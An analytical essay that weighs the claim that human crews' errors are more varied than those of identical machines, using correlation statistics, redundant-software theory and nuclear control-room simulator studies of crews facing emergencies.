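# Whether human crews' errors are more independent than identical machines' errors

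## The claim about varied human error, and how to measure shared error

Armed forces increasingly leave it to software to find, choose and strike targets, and they have to decide which steps a person must still approve. Writers on the subject usually classify weapons by the operator's role. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for an operator to authorise each engagement, a supervised one continues unless the operator stops it, and a fully autonomous one chooses and attacks targets with nobody able to intervene. The reasons for keeping an operator are partly legal and moral, and partly about safety. One safety argument is that people err in varied ways, so their mistakes stay scattered across a force, while machines running the same software all make the same mistakes.

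If that is right, a force of many crews could be safer than a fleet of machines even if each machine errs less often than each crew. The argument is statistical, so it can be tested once a few terms are defined. A crew is a small team of people who operate one weapon, ship, aircraft or control room. A one-build fleet is a set of machines running the same version of the same software. A unit is one crew or one machine.

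### Scharre's argument and its later use

Paul Scharre (2016) set out the argument in detail in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He was then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and his report compares autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons on safety alone. Its main measure is "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. This increases with a bigger warhead, more munitions, a longer range or a longer delay before someone intervenes. He illustrates this with several anti-radar weapons that share one faulty seeker. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has chosen, so the fault has little opportunity to do harm. The Harpy, which circles over a wide area looking for radars, can search for more than two and a half hours and hit one wrong target.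 A fully autonomous drone with the same seeker could hit several before it ran out of missiles.

He then argues that a flaw in one system is probably present in every identical system, so a military has to count the potential damage from all the copies in operation at once. The most extreme case is mass fratricide, in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side.

He writes that people, by contrast, "tend to be idiosyncratic", and that two people in the same situation may reach very different conclusions. He thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people across a battlefield would make the same mistake in the same way. He grants that autonomous weapons may fail less often than human-controlled ones, but worries that they would fail together.

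Scharre offers this as reasoning, and the passage cites no data on how similar people's errors are. The cases in his report mostly support a related argument, that a person can act as a fail-safe by noticing that a system is going wrong and stopping it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was false and reported a malfunction. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war, and people then halted the system before it could do more harm. A fail-safe needs one alert person with time to act, whether or not other people would make the same errors. Petrov's decision also doesn't show how many of a hundred officers would have judged the same warning to be false.

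Later writers have kept the half of the argument about machines. The defence analyst Branko Ruzic, in Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), contrasts the Patriot failure of 2003, which he locates in a single battery's identification system, with a future failure that would recur on every node running the same AI model. The contrast may understate how widely the Patriot's errors recurred. By Scharre's account, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16 a day after the first shoot-down, and the F-16 fired on it. Patriot batteries had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) compares military AI with animals used in war and argues that networking is a reason to control AI more tightly, because a mistake in one AI system can spread to large numbers of combat platforms, while an animal's mistakes tend to be confined to one context.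 Neither work measures how far human crews' errors coincide. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre bases his case for human control on the speed of AI-driven war, unreliable outputs and enemy manipulation, and does not repeat the point about human variety.

In a similar civilian debate, critics of "algorithmic monoculture" object to a single algorithm making all the hiring or lending decisions in a field. They compare this to a region that plants one crop and can lose the whole harvest to one pest. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a quick analogy with agriculture should convince nobody. They point out that a designer can combine the varied algorithms into one "ensemble", which does at least as well as the variety it replaces and often better. The reply has some force for weapons too, since useful variety need not come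 from people. But if every machine runs a copy of the same ensemble, the fleet errs less often while the copies still err together. The claim about varied human error tends to blur the difference between how often errors occur and whether they occur together.

### Three questions inside one claim

Suppose ten air-defence units each face the same ten situations, and each unit gets one of the ten wrong. The ten errors might fall one to a situation, so that in each situation nine units are right and one is wrong. Or they might all fall in a single situation, where the whole force fails at once. The error rate, p, the chance that a unit errs in a situation of a given kind, is 0.1 either way. So how often units err has to be measured separately from whether they err in the same situations.

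*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction for machine-learning models. Its measure of shared failure is the "conjunctive error", which occurs when every model in a set gets the same case wrong, as when every bank in a town turns down the same applicant. The conjunctive error can stay high even when each model has a respectable error rate.

Whether units err in the same direction is a separate question from whether they err at the same time. When the choice is between firing and holding fire, and the aircraft on the screen is a friendly airliner, the only possible error is to fire, so units that err together also err in the same direction. Units can err together in different directions when they have more options, or when one cause affects units facing different aircraft. For example, a faulty recognition table might cause opposite errors at the same time, leading one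 crew to fire on a friendly aircraft and another to hold fire against an attacker.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) distinguished faults that make several programs give different wrong outputs on the same input from faults that make them give identical wrong outputs. They counted both as "coincident errors" because a system doing a critical job fails in either case. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings of the identical kind, in which language models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

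Scharre's wording, "precisely the same mistake in precisely the same way", is about whether errors go in the same direction, which is a rather easy test for human variety to pass. Every crew in a force could fail in the same hour, and his claim about human variety would still be true if each failed in a different way. The strict wording is about right for mass fratricide, where the harm comes from many units firing on friends. It is too strict for a force that has to stop an attack, because any mixture of errors will let the attacker through.

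### The chance that two units fail together

Two units' errors are independent when an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. If both units have the same error rate p, the chance that both err is then p × p. The error correlation, ρ, measures how far a pair departs from independence. It ranges from 0 (independent) to 1 (the two always err together).

The formula takes three steps. Score each unit 1 if it errs and 0 if it does not. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The product of the two scores equals 1 only when both units err, so the covariance of the scores is the chance of a joint error minus p². Correlation is covariance divided by variance:

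ρ = (P(both err) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

Turned round, this gives the joint failure chance:

P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is what chance alone produces, and the second comes from errors the units share. If each unit errs once in a hundred situations (p = 0.01), the numbers are as follows.

| ρ | Chance that both err | Roughly once in | Chance that the second errs, given that the first has |
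|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 10,000 situations | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 920 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.0031 | 330 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 |

When errors are rare, even a small correlation makes joint failure much more likely. With an error rate p of 0.01, a correlation ρ equal to that rate about doubles the chance that two units fail together, compared with independence. A correlation of 0.1, which many fields would consider weak, makes joint failures about eleven times as frequent as they would be if errors were independent. The correlation can be only slightly negative, because at p = 0.01 the two units never fail together once ρ reaches about −0.01, its lowest possible value.

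The formula also shows how much varied errors reduce joint failure. Two machines that always fail together (ρ = 1) have a joint failure chance equal to their individual error rate. Suppose two crews each err once in a hundred situations. If the crews' errors are independent, the machines need an error rate a hundred times lower than the crews' to match their joint failure rate. If the crews' errors correlate at 0.3, an error rate about three times lower is enough. The argument from human variety therefore depends on the size of ρ for crews, which we cannot learn from the description of their errors as "idiosyncratic".

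### One scale for three kinds of evidence

Evidence about shared error comes from fields that measure it differently. Two of their measures equal ρ when the units being compared have equal error rates.

The first comes from vision science. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether people and image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures. They begin with the share of trials on which two observers are both right or both wrong. That share misleads when read alone, because two observers who are each right 99 per cent of the time will agree on about 98 per cent of trials by luck. So they subtract the agreement that luck would produce and divide by the most that anyone could achieve beyond luck:

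κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This is Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between raters, which the three researchers call "error consistency" when they apply it to errors. If both have the same error rate p, expected agreement is p² + (1 − p)², or 1 − 2p(1 − p). Observed agreement is the chance that both err plus the chance that neither does, or 1 − 2p + 2P(both err). Substituting the formula for joint failure gives 1 − 2p(1 − p) + 2ρp(1 − p). Subtracting the expected agreement leaves 2ρp(1 − p), and dividing that by 2p(1 − p) gives ρ.

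Geirhos and colleagues decline to compare kappa with the ordinary correlation coefficient, ρ, because earlier work found correlation a poor measure of agreement. That objection doesn't apply to right-or-wrong scores with equal error rates, since the two numbers are then identical. When the rates differ, kappa is always nearer to zero, though often only slightly. In one of their tests, on silhouettes of objects, people were right 75 per cent of the time on average and the networks 54 per cent, and at those rates kappa is about nine tenths of ρ. If one unit errs 1 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent, kappa falls to about three quarters of ρ. Such a pair could not reach ρ = 1 anyway, because the worse unit must fail alone in at least four situations in a hundred.

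Kappa depends only on whether each answer was right or wrong, so two observers who both misidentify a picture of a cat count as consistent even if one calls it a dog and the other a chair. Like ρ, it measures whether errors occur in the same situations but not whether they are in the same direction.

The other measure belongs to human reliability analysis, the engineering discipline that estimates how often people fail at safety-critical tasks. Its analysts have long had to say how much more likely a second failure becomes once a first has happened. They express this as a degree of dependence, d, running from 0 to 100 per cent, which is the fraction of the remaining distance to certainty that the first failure covers:

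P(second errs, given that the first has) = p + d(1 − p)

Multiplying by p, the chance of the first failure, gives a joint chance of p² + dp(1 − p). This is the formula above with d in place of ρ. A degree of dependence of 30 per cent is therefore equivalent to an error correlation of 0.3, again provided that the two failures are equally likely when considered separately.

Values of d and kappa are not interchangeable, even though they share a scale. Analysts normally use d for successive actions within one crew, such as a slip and the colleague's check that should catch it, and they choose its value from a few fixed levels. A value for two people at one console does not apply to two ships fifty miles apart. Kappa usually describes separate observers who never meet.

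Rare errors also make shared error hard to measure. Two independent units with p = 0.01 would fail together 0.016 times on average in 160 situations, the number of pictures each observer saw in two of the tests that Geirhos and colleagues analysed. Units with ρ = 0.3 would fail together about 0.5 times. In most runs the tester would see no joint failure in either case and could not tell the two apart. With p = 0.25, the averages are 10 and 19 joint failures, a difference the tester can hope to detect. The three researchers therefore wanted tasks on which performance was neither perfect nor at chance level. But a correlation measured on hard tasks then has to stand in for the correlation of rare errors in competent crews, and the two are not necessarily equal.

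### How many independent units a force is worth

Scharre's argument relies on large numbers, the thousands of people across a battlefield. Correlation limits how much large numbers can help. The effective number, which measures this limit, is the number of independent units that would give the same averaging benefit as the actual correlated units.

Take n units with error rate p and the same correlation ρ between every pair, and look at the share of them that err in a given situation. On average that share is p, whatever the correlation. What changes is how widely it swings from one situation to the next. The variance of the share combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and works out at

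p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For m independent units the variance would be p(1 − p)/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, m rises towards 1/ρ and never passes it.

| ρ | 10 units | 100 units | 1,000 units | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 19.6 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.26 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

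If the correlation between crews' errors is 0.3, expanding a force from ten crews to a thousand adds the equivalent of about two thirds of one independent crew. If the correlation is 0.01, the larger force is much steadier than the smaller one.

In research on expert advice, Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled a decision-maker who consults several sources with correlated errors. They found that these sources carry only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. They also report that the value of each added source can drop very quickly, and that the loss of precision compared with the independent case can be remarkably large. The result surprised people, and *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) was written to give the intuition behind it.

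An effective number of 3.3 describes how steady the average is. It does not mean that a disaster requires 3.3 separate failures, so raising p = 0.01 to the power 3.3 does not give the chance that a large force fails completely. That calculation gives about two in ten million situations, and the true figure could be thousands of times higher.

### Why separate crews can still fail together

Eckhardt and Lee, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, showed that units that never communicate do not necessarily err independently. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote among the finished programs is supposed to mask any one team's errors. Engineers had good reason to treat the failures of separate hardware parts as independent, since parts mostly wear out on their own, and it was tempting to assume the same of programs.

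The model starts from a quantity that they call the intensity of coincident errors, θ(x): the share of all the programmers who might have done the job whose program would fail on input x. Now pick two programs at random. On any fixed input each fails with chance θ(x), and since the two have nothing to do with each other, both fail with chance θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that turn up in use gives the overall rates. The error rate p is the average of θ, and the joint failure chance is the average of θ². The average of a square exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance, so

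P(both err) = p² + Var(θ)

Comparing this with the earlier formula gives ρ = Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)). The failures are independent only if θ is the same for every input that arises, meaning no input is harder than any other. The two authors thought this unlikely in most applications.

They illustrate the point with two similar coins. Each has a 0.4 chance of tails under one condition and 0.6 under another, and each condition comes up half the time. Each coin therefore shows tails half the time overall, so the chance of two tails would be 0.25 if the coins were independent. The actual chance is the average of 0.16 and 0.36, which is 0.26. The results have a correlation of 0.04 because both coins respond to the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

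The same derivation applies to human crews, with crews in place of programs and situations in place of inputs. If 0.1 per cent of crews err in the nine situations in ten that are easy, and 9.1 per cent err in the tenth, perhaps one with a cluttered radar picture, the overall error rate is 1 per cent. Two crews that have never met will then fail together about eight times as often as they would if their errors were independent, with a correlation of about 0.07. Bad weather or an ambiguous radar echo is enough to produce this correlation, even without shared orders or radio contact. Any influence between crews adds to it.

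Crews' errors can look "idiosyncratic" within a situation and still be strongly correlated across situations. Suppose that about 3 per cent of situations are hard, that 31 per cent of crews err in the hard ones, and that nobody errs in the rest. Anyone who watched crews in a hard situation would see them disagree, with about seven in ten getting it right, and might well conclude that people vary widely. Yet across all situations the error rate is about 0.01 and the error correlation is about 0.3. Scharre's observation that different people may reach different conclusions is therefore true but does not establish that their errors are independent.

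In a fleet where every machine runs the same build, ρ equals 1, its maximum, if the software always gives the same output for the same input and every machine receives exactly the same input. Either all the machines err or none does, so the share that err is always 0 or 1 and its variance is as large as it can be.

Even a small correlation between programs' failures can make majority voting much less effective. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ, so they made up a distribution that seemed reasonable to them. Under it, no program fails on almost 99 per cent of inputs, 10 per cent of programs fail on the worst inputs, and the average program fails twice in ten thousand inputs. These figures imply a correlation of only about 0.03. Yet a majority vote among five programs cuts the failure rate by only about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five if the programs failed independently.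 Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen programs, while the independence formula gives five.

They also found that adding voters doesn't help on inputs where θ is above one half. Most programs are wrong on such an input, so a larger group is more likely to have a wrong majority. As the group grows, the chance that the majority errs approaches the share of inputs on which θ exceeds one half (plus half the share on which it equals one half exactly). In one of their examples, the failure rate stays at or above five in a million however many versions vote. For a large force of crews, the equivalent figure is the share of situations that most crews would get wrong. If there are no such situations, a majority of a very large force will almost never err together, even with a sizeable correlation, but a single common situation that most crews get wrong is enough to change that.

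The theorem concerns the average over pairs drawn from a population, so two particular programs may still fail on entirely different inputs. The authors compare this to getting two heads in two tosses, which does not prove that a coin is biased. Choosing units deliberately can also give better results than drawing them at random. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extends the model to teams that use different methods, and shows that their versions could in theory fail together even less often than independent ones. This is possible because a covariance between two difficulty patterns replaces the variance in the formula, and a covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Crews trained in one school and drilled on one manual seem more like random draws from a single population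 than like teams using deliberately different methods, so this result gives little reason to expect their errors to be independent.

The question of independence also applies to pairing a person with a machine. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write and test software, takes up the objection that "humans share a substrate too". People follow a common curriculum and read the same textbooks, and an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programming teams working separately make correlated mistakes. Its answer is that a human reviewer and a generative model come from different training with different aims, and some evidence suggests that they fail in different places. The independence of a given person and machine still has to be measured, and a badly organised review can easily destroy any independence they have.

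Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient such as ρ could capture how several programs fail together, and a small calculation supports them. Two forces of ten units can both have p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.3. In the first, as in the example above, 3 per cent of situations are hard, and each unit errs in about 31 per cent of those. In the second, the units all act identically in 30 per cent of situations and independently in the rest. The forces have the same error rate, pairwise correlation and effective number, but all ten units err together about once in four million situations in the first and about three times in a thousand in the second, which is more than ten thousand times as often. In large forces, there is a similar difference in the risk of mass failure, in which at least half of the units that face a situation err in it. Two forces with the same ρ can therefore run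 very different risks of the event that worried Scharre.

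## Comparing different crews in the same emergency

In Eckhardt and Lee's formula, the error correlation between crews depends on how much the share of crews that err varies between situations. Measuring that share requires many crews to face the same situation. Accident records rarely allow this, because an accident usually happens to one crew and can't be rerun with another. In a simulator, researchers can put many crews through the same emergency and count how many fail.

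Nuclear control rooms suit this kind of experiment because their operators are licensed, work in small teams, follow written emergency procedures and practise in simulators that reproduce a whole plant. A reactor's risk assessment includes the chance that its crew fails to act, but methods of human reliability analysis (HRA) give different estimates of it. Two large studies therefore compared the methods' predictions with what real crews did in a simulator. Their failure counts can also be used to examine whether crews err independently, though neither study set out to measure this.

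### Fourteen crews at Halden

The larger one, the International HRA Empirical Study, ran its simulations in autumn 2006 in a research simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway (Bye, Lois and colleagues, 2011). Fourteen crews took part, each with a shift supervisor, a reactor operator and an assistant. They had about eight hours of preparation, because Halden's control room uses screens and their own plant uses panels. Every crew then faced two accidents, each in a routine and a complicated version.

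The first accident was a broken tube in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor passes through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water. A break lets radioactive water into the steam side. The crew must find which of the three steam generators is leaking, isolate it, cool the reactor, lower its pressure to stop the leak, and then shut off the emergency water injection. In the complicated version, a steam pipe broke at almost the same time, and all the radiation readings on the steam side, which crews normally use to recognize a broken tube, failed.

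In the second accident the steam generators lost their water supply, so the reactor lost its normal means of shedding heat. The last resort is "bleed and feed", in which the crew opens relief valves on the reactor circuit and pumps in cold water. The procedure calls for this when the level in two of the three steam generators drops below 12 per cent, or when reactor pressure gets too high. In the complicated version, two of the three level gauges stuck above 12 per cent while the steam generators ran dry, so the procedure's water-level condition was never met. The procedure also included trying another pump, which was too weak to help.

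A crew failed a task if it missed a deadline or target for that task. For instance, it had 20 minutes to isolate the leaking steam generator in the routine version and 25 in the complicated one. A Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), gives the failure counts.

| Task | Routine version: crews that failed | Complicated version: crews that failed |
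|---|---|---|
| **Broken tube** | | |
| Find and isolate the leaking steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor quickly | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower the reactor pressure quickly | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency injection | 0 of 14 | not counted |
| Shut off a leaking valve, indicator reading "open" | not included | 0 of 7 |
| Shut off a leaking valve, indicator reading "closed" | not included | 7 of 7 |
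| **Loss of water supply** | | |
| Start bleed and feed before the steam generators run dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Start it within 25 minutes after that, having missed the first deadline | no crew needed to | 0 of 7 |

Simulator problems left only ten crews with usable data for the second accident. Crews failed 3 of 66 attempts in the routine versions and 23 of 73 in the complicated versions. Those 23 failures were spread very unevenly, with 21 of them on three tasks.

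### One valve, two indicator readings

The valve task came near the end of the complicated tube accident. To lower the pressure, a crew opens a relief valve and then closes it again. This time the valve stuck slightly open and kept passing about 6 per cent of its flow. Closing a second valve on the same line, the block valve, easily stops the leak, and the crew had five minutes to order this. The indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open for half the crews and wrongly showed it as closed for the other half.

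All seven crews with the correct reading succeeded. Five gave the order within 30 seconds, without discussion, and the slowest took just under three minutes. All seven crews with the false reading missed the deadline. If seven of the 14 crews would have failed whichever reading they had, a random split into two equal groups would put all seven in the false-reading group only once in 3,432 times.

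The crews that got the false reading, all of which failed on the valve, were not the weaker ones. Bye and colleagues give crew-by-crew times for the earlier search for the leaking steam generator, and these crews were about four minutes faster on average than those that got the correct reading. Only two of the seven missed the 25-minute limit, compared with five of the seven that got the correct reading.

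These crews acted much alike in the five minutes. The next steps of the procedure are to check whether reactor pressure is rising or at least stable. Emergency injection was making up for the small leak, so the pressure looked acceptable to six of the seven crews, and they moved on. After that, their actions differed. One crew, whose pressure was falling, closed the block valve 53 seconds late, on the initiative of a reactor operator who did not tell his colleagues. Three others closed it after 18, 23 and 33 minutes, and three never did. Two of those three had recognised fairly early that the reactor was losing water, and one of the two moved quickly to the right procedure for a leak, but the third never understood the problem. The crews' responses varied widely over the half hour, but that variety did not help any crew close the valve by the deadline.

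This may not have been human error at all. Bye and colleagues write that the crews had no obvious reason to investigate the valve in those five minutes, and they attribute the failures mainly to the misleading indicator and the weak signs of a leak. The pressure relief tank, into which the valve discharges, would have revealed the leak, but only if a crew checked it. Who was to blame matters little for the argument about varied human error, because people with different experience and leadership styles, given the same false reading and little time, all failed to act. Taken by themselves, the two halves of this comparison give error rates of 0 and 1, which is the highest correlation possible.

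With only seven crews, the result doesn't establish that every crew would fail. If the true failure rate were 65 per cent, all seven would still fail about one time in twenty. But even at that rate, most crews in a large force would fail.

Experts did not necessarily foresee that the false reading would mislead crews. Liao, Bone and colleagues (2012) report in *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* that one team of analysts estimated a 0.025 chance of failure on the valve task with the false reading. The team had assumed that crews already working through a procedure would not need to diagnose anything else. A military planner who estimates error rates from a task description could easily make the same mistake.

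### When crews see through a false reading

Although the stuck level gauges gave false readings, three crews of ten started bleed and feed in time. *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), the final report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, accepts only one of the three as a real success. In that crew, the reactor operator noticed that the levels were abnormal, concluded that the true levels were below 12 per cent, and persuaded the supervisor to act. The other two crews succeeded by accident. One had started emergency injection when the procedure did not call for it, and the other had failed to lower the pressure in the steam generators. In both cases, the reactor pressure rose until it set off the second trigger for bleed and feed.

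Variety did help some crews succeed, but two of the three succeeded because they departed from the expected response. Such departures give some protection that a force of identical machines would not have, but they are hard to rely on because they could do harm in another emergency. Two of the seven late crews had also suspected the gauges, and both were busy with the pump that could not help. In one of these crews, the operators doubted the readings but the supervisor disagreed.

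Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, report on the smaller second study, in which four crews of five licensed operators used the training simulator at an American plant. The results were again very uneven:

| Task in the US study | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Protect the reactor coolant pumps after they lose their cooling | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a broken steam generator after a loss of water supply | 3 of 4 |
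| Start bleed and feed after a loss of water supply | 0 of 4 |
| Handle a standard broken tube | 0 of 3 |

The bleed-and-feed task contained a false reading too. A pump appeared to be delivering full flow to the steam generators, but a valve left open diverted all of it, and the control room had no indicator for that valve. All four crews still started bleed and feed within their 45 minutes. The task that all four failed was difficult mostly because the crews were distracted. A failed electrical panel set off many alarms and forced them to control much of the plant by hand, which hid the loss of cooling to the pumps. Once they recognised the loss, they had only a minute to stop the pumps.

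These cases suggest that a false reading makes nearly all crews fail when time is short and the other clues are weak, but that crews can recover when they have more time to look. In the stuck-gauge case, for example, the level displays showed flat lines at different heights after the steam generators had run dry. This made the fault easier to recognise, and all seven late crews started bleed and feed before the second deadline.

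### How much the crews varied

Much in these studies supports the argument from human variety. In the complicated version, crews took from just under 20 minutes to more than 45 to isolate the leaking steam generator. Most crews reached the right procedure by interpreting the plant's condition themselves, mainly from the rising level in one steam generator, rather than by following a written instruction to switch. When cooling the reactor in the routine version, eight crews followed the procedure's route without trouble and two used only the steam generators' relief valves. The other four released steam so fast that they triggered an automatic shut-off, and they had to work out what had happened.

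NRC attributes this variation to two causes. Small differences in a crew's early actions changed the state of the plant, and so changed what the crew saw later. Crews also differed in how they divided tasks, shared information and made decisions. In some of the weaker crews, the supervisor was too passive, or so involved in details that nobody had an overview. Experience did not distinguish good performances from poor ones.

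Later studies at Halden also found that crews varied but shared some difficulties. *Informing HRA by Empirical Data* (Bye, 2018) summarises a study by Massaiu and Holmgren that gave American crews emergencies their procedures did not fully fit. The crews differed greatly, yet every crew handled something inappropriately in every scenario. Crews that followed the procedures strictly generally did worse. In another Halden study, crews that thought well as a team diagnosed complicated accidents faster, but team thinking made no difference to diagnosis time in standard accidents.

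Differences in timing can matter even when all the crews start out wrong. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* describes the crews that missed the first bleed-and-feed deadline as acting shortly afterwards, but the times NRC gives are more spread out than this suggests: 4, 6, 7, 9, 15, 17 and 24 minutes after the steam generators ran dry. Seven of the ten crews were in error when the generators ran dry, three were still in error ten minutes later, and one was still in error after twenty minutes. That crew came within a minute of missing the second deadline too.

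The size of a shared failure therefore depends on when it is measured. Reactor crews usually have time to correct an error late, and missing these deadlines did not necessarily mean damage to the core. A crew that has wrongly fired a missile may have no chance to correct the error. If a false identification appears on many consoles and each crew has a minute to decide, the share of crews that are wrong in that minute matters most. Differences in how soon crews would have recognised the mistake help little in that case, but they could help a lot during a long patrol or a blockade.

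### Estimating the error correlation between crews

We can roughly estimate ρ from the counts if we treat each task as one kind of situation. The twelve tasks are the eight routine and complicated tasks in the tube accident, the second valve reading (counted separately), and three tasks in the loss of water supply. Their average error rate, with each task weighted equally, is p = 0.213.

The variance of the twelve error rates is 0.112. Some of this is sampling noise, since 14 crews would not give exactly the same count on every task even if all the tasks were equally hard. For a task on which a share r of n crews failed, the noise is about r(1 − r)/(n − 1). This averages 0.006 over the twelve tasks, leaving about 0.106 as real variation in difficulty. Dividing by p(1 − p), which is 0.168, gives

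ρ ≈ 0.106 / 0.168 ≈ 0.63

At that correlation, two crews chosen at random would both fail a randomly chosen task about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 per cent if their failures were independent. For fourteen such crews, the effective number of independent crews would be about 1.5.

The estimate is sensitive to which tasks go into it, so it is worth repeating the calculation for different sets.

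| Tasks included | Average error rate | Estimated ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve Halden tasks | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| The same twelve and the four US tasks | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Halden tasks without the falsely "closed" valve | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Eight Halden tasks whose key readings were sound | 0.04 | about 0 |
| The same eight, with the targets applied literally | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Removing a single task, the valve with the false reading, lowers ρ from 0.63 to 0.41. The fourth row leaves out every task for which a key reading was false or missing: that valve, the search for the leaking steam generator without radiation readings, and both bleed-and-feed deadlines with the stuck gauges. Crews failed 21 of 38 attempts at these four tasks and 5 of 101 at the other eight. On those eight, the failures are distributed roughly as they would be if the crews erred independently.

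This is the best support in the data for the claim that people's errors are varied, but it is weak because there were only five failures. If crews failed independently on these tasks, there would be about one pair of crews failing the same task on average, and the data contain one. A true correlation of 0.1 would produce about four pairs on average, but pairs tend to come in clusters, so it could easily produce one or none.

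The near-zero figure also depends on how the researchers scored the crews. The procedure told crews to bring the reactor pressure below the pressure in the broken steam generator. Five crews did not lower it enough in the routine version, and seven did not in the complicated one. The researchers excused most of them because a small shortfall did not prevent the next steps. They also excused one crew that was late to isolate the leak because it had correctly used a newly introduced procedure. If all these cases count as failures, the correlation on the eight tasks rises to 0.26. Many crews apparently treated "less than" as "equal to", which looks like a shared habit rather than a random slip. The researchers had good reasons for their scoring, but if the exact target had mattered, these crews would have failed in the same way.

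### What the estimate can and cannot support

The designers meant the complicated scenarios to be hard, and included false readings so that some crews would fail. Such situations are presumably much rarer in real operations than in these twelve tasks. The real correlation may therefore be much lower, but that depends on how reliable the crews are the rest of the time.

Suppose that one situation in a hundred resembles the four Halden tasks with bad readings, and that in all the others every crew has the same small chance of error. If that chance is 5 per cent, most errors occur in ordinary situations and ρ is only about 0.07. If it is 0.1 per cent, ρ is about 0.65, because almost all errors come from the rare situations in which many crews err. Better training on ordinary tasks can therefore make crews' errors rarer but more correlated. This means the argument from human variety is weakest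 for highly competent crews, which a military would most want.

The overall correlation does not depend heavily on the strict deadlines. In the complicated tube accident, seven crews missed the 25-minute limit for the search. Eleven would have missed a limit of 22 minutes, and only three would have missed a limit of 30. Using the 30-minute count still gives an overall estimate of about 0.64, because most of the correlation comes from tasks on which nearly all the crews failed or nearly all succeeded.

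The small number of crews is a harder problem. According to Bye, the Halden data give no strong evidence about error rates much below 0.05 to 0.1. They can show that some situations are too hard for most crews, but not how often a good crew errs in an easy one. The same crews also did all twelve tasks in sequence, and a late start on one could affect the next, so the tasks are not independent trials.

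All 14 Halden crews came from one plant and used procedures from the same source, so the estimate applies to crews with a lot in common. Crews from several plants might differ more. The Halden crews also all worked in an unfamiliar control room, with fewer people than they would have had at home. NRC thinks the missing operator made it harder to notice the stuck gauges. Full crews might have made fewer errors, which would probably have lowered the correlation too.

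More simulator data would help with some of this. By 2018, Halden had run about sixty crews through more than 250 simulations. Routine training could supply far more data, and Bye discusses SACADA, a system for recording how crews perform on training objectives and what made the situation difficult. But he warns that very challenging cases seldom come up in normal training, so its records would mostly show ordinary errors and include few situations in which many crews fail together. He also doubts that SACADA's categories fit specific failures closely enough to be used without further analysis.

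Finally, the Halden crews were civilian operators dealing with broken machinery. A weapon crew often has less time and may face an opponent who is trying to create false readings. Both differences seem likely to raise the correlation between crews' errors, since the Halden crews failed together most when time was short and an instrument reading was misleading. But crews on separate ships or at separate radar sites may see different readings, whereas every Halden crew in a given group saw the same fault. An air-defence force could settle much of this by running several dozen of its own crews through one recorded engagement, giving half of them a correct identification and the rest a false one.

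## Checking whether errors spread within a crew

The Halden comparisons treated each crew as a single unit, but members of a crew also check one another. One member reads the display, another confirms the reading and a third gives the order, so an error does harm only if it gets past all of them. These checks help only to the extent that the members' errors are independent. A second person adds little if they would misread the same display or just accept what the first person said.

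Whether members of one crew err together is a separate question from whether different crews do. Good internal checks, like better training on ordinary tasks, can raise the correlation between crews' errors. Suppose that an operator working alone errs in 1 per cent of ordinary situations, and that one situation in a hundred contains a false reading that misleads 90 per cent of operators. The overall error rate is 1.9 per cent, and the errors of separate operators correlate at 0.42. If each operator is given a checker who judges the situation afresh, and a failure counts only when both are wrong, the error rate falls to 0.8 per cent, but the correlation between these two-person crews rises to 0.80. The checkers catch nearly all the scattered errors but miss most of the shared ones, because the false reading still misleads both members of 81 per cent of crews. Crews err less than half as often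 overall, but most of them still fail together in about one situation in a hundred.

### THERP's five levels of dependence

Most work on errors within a crew starts from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for nuclear plants. Paglioni and Groth note in *Dependency Idioms for Quantitative Human Reliability Analysis* (2024) that the field has relied on key parts of THERP, including its treatment of dependence, for nearly 60 years.

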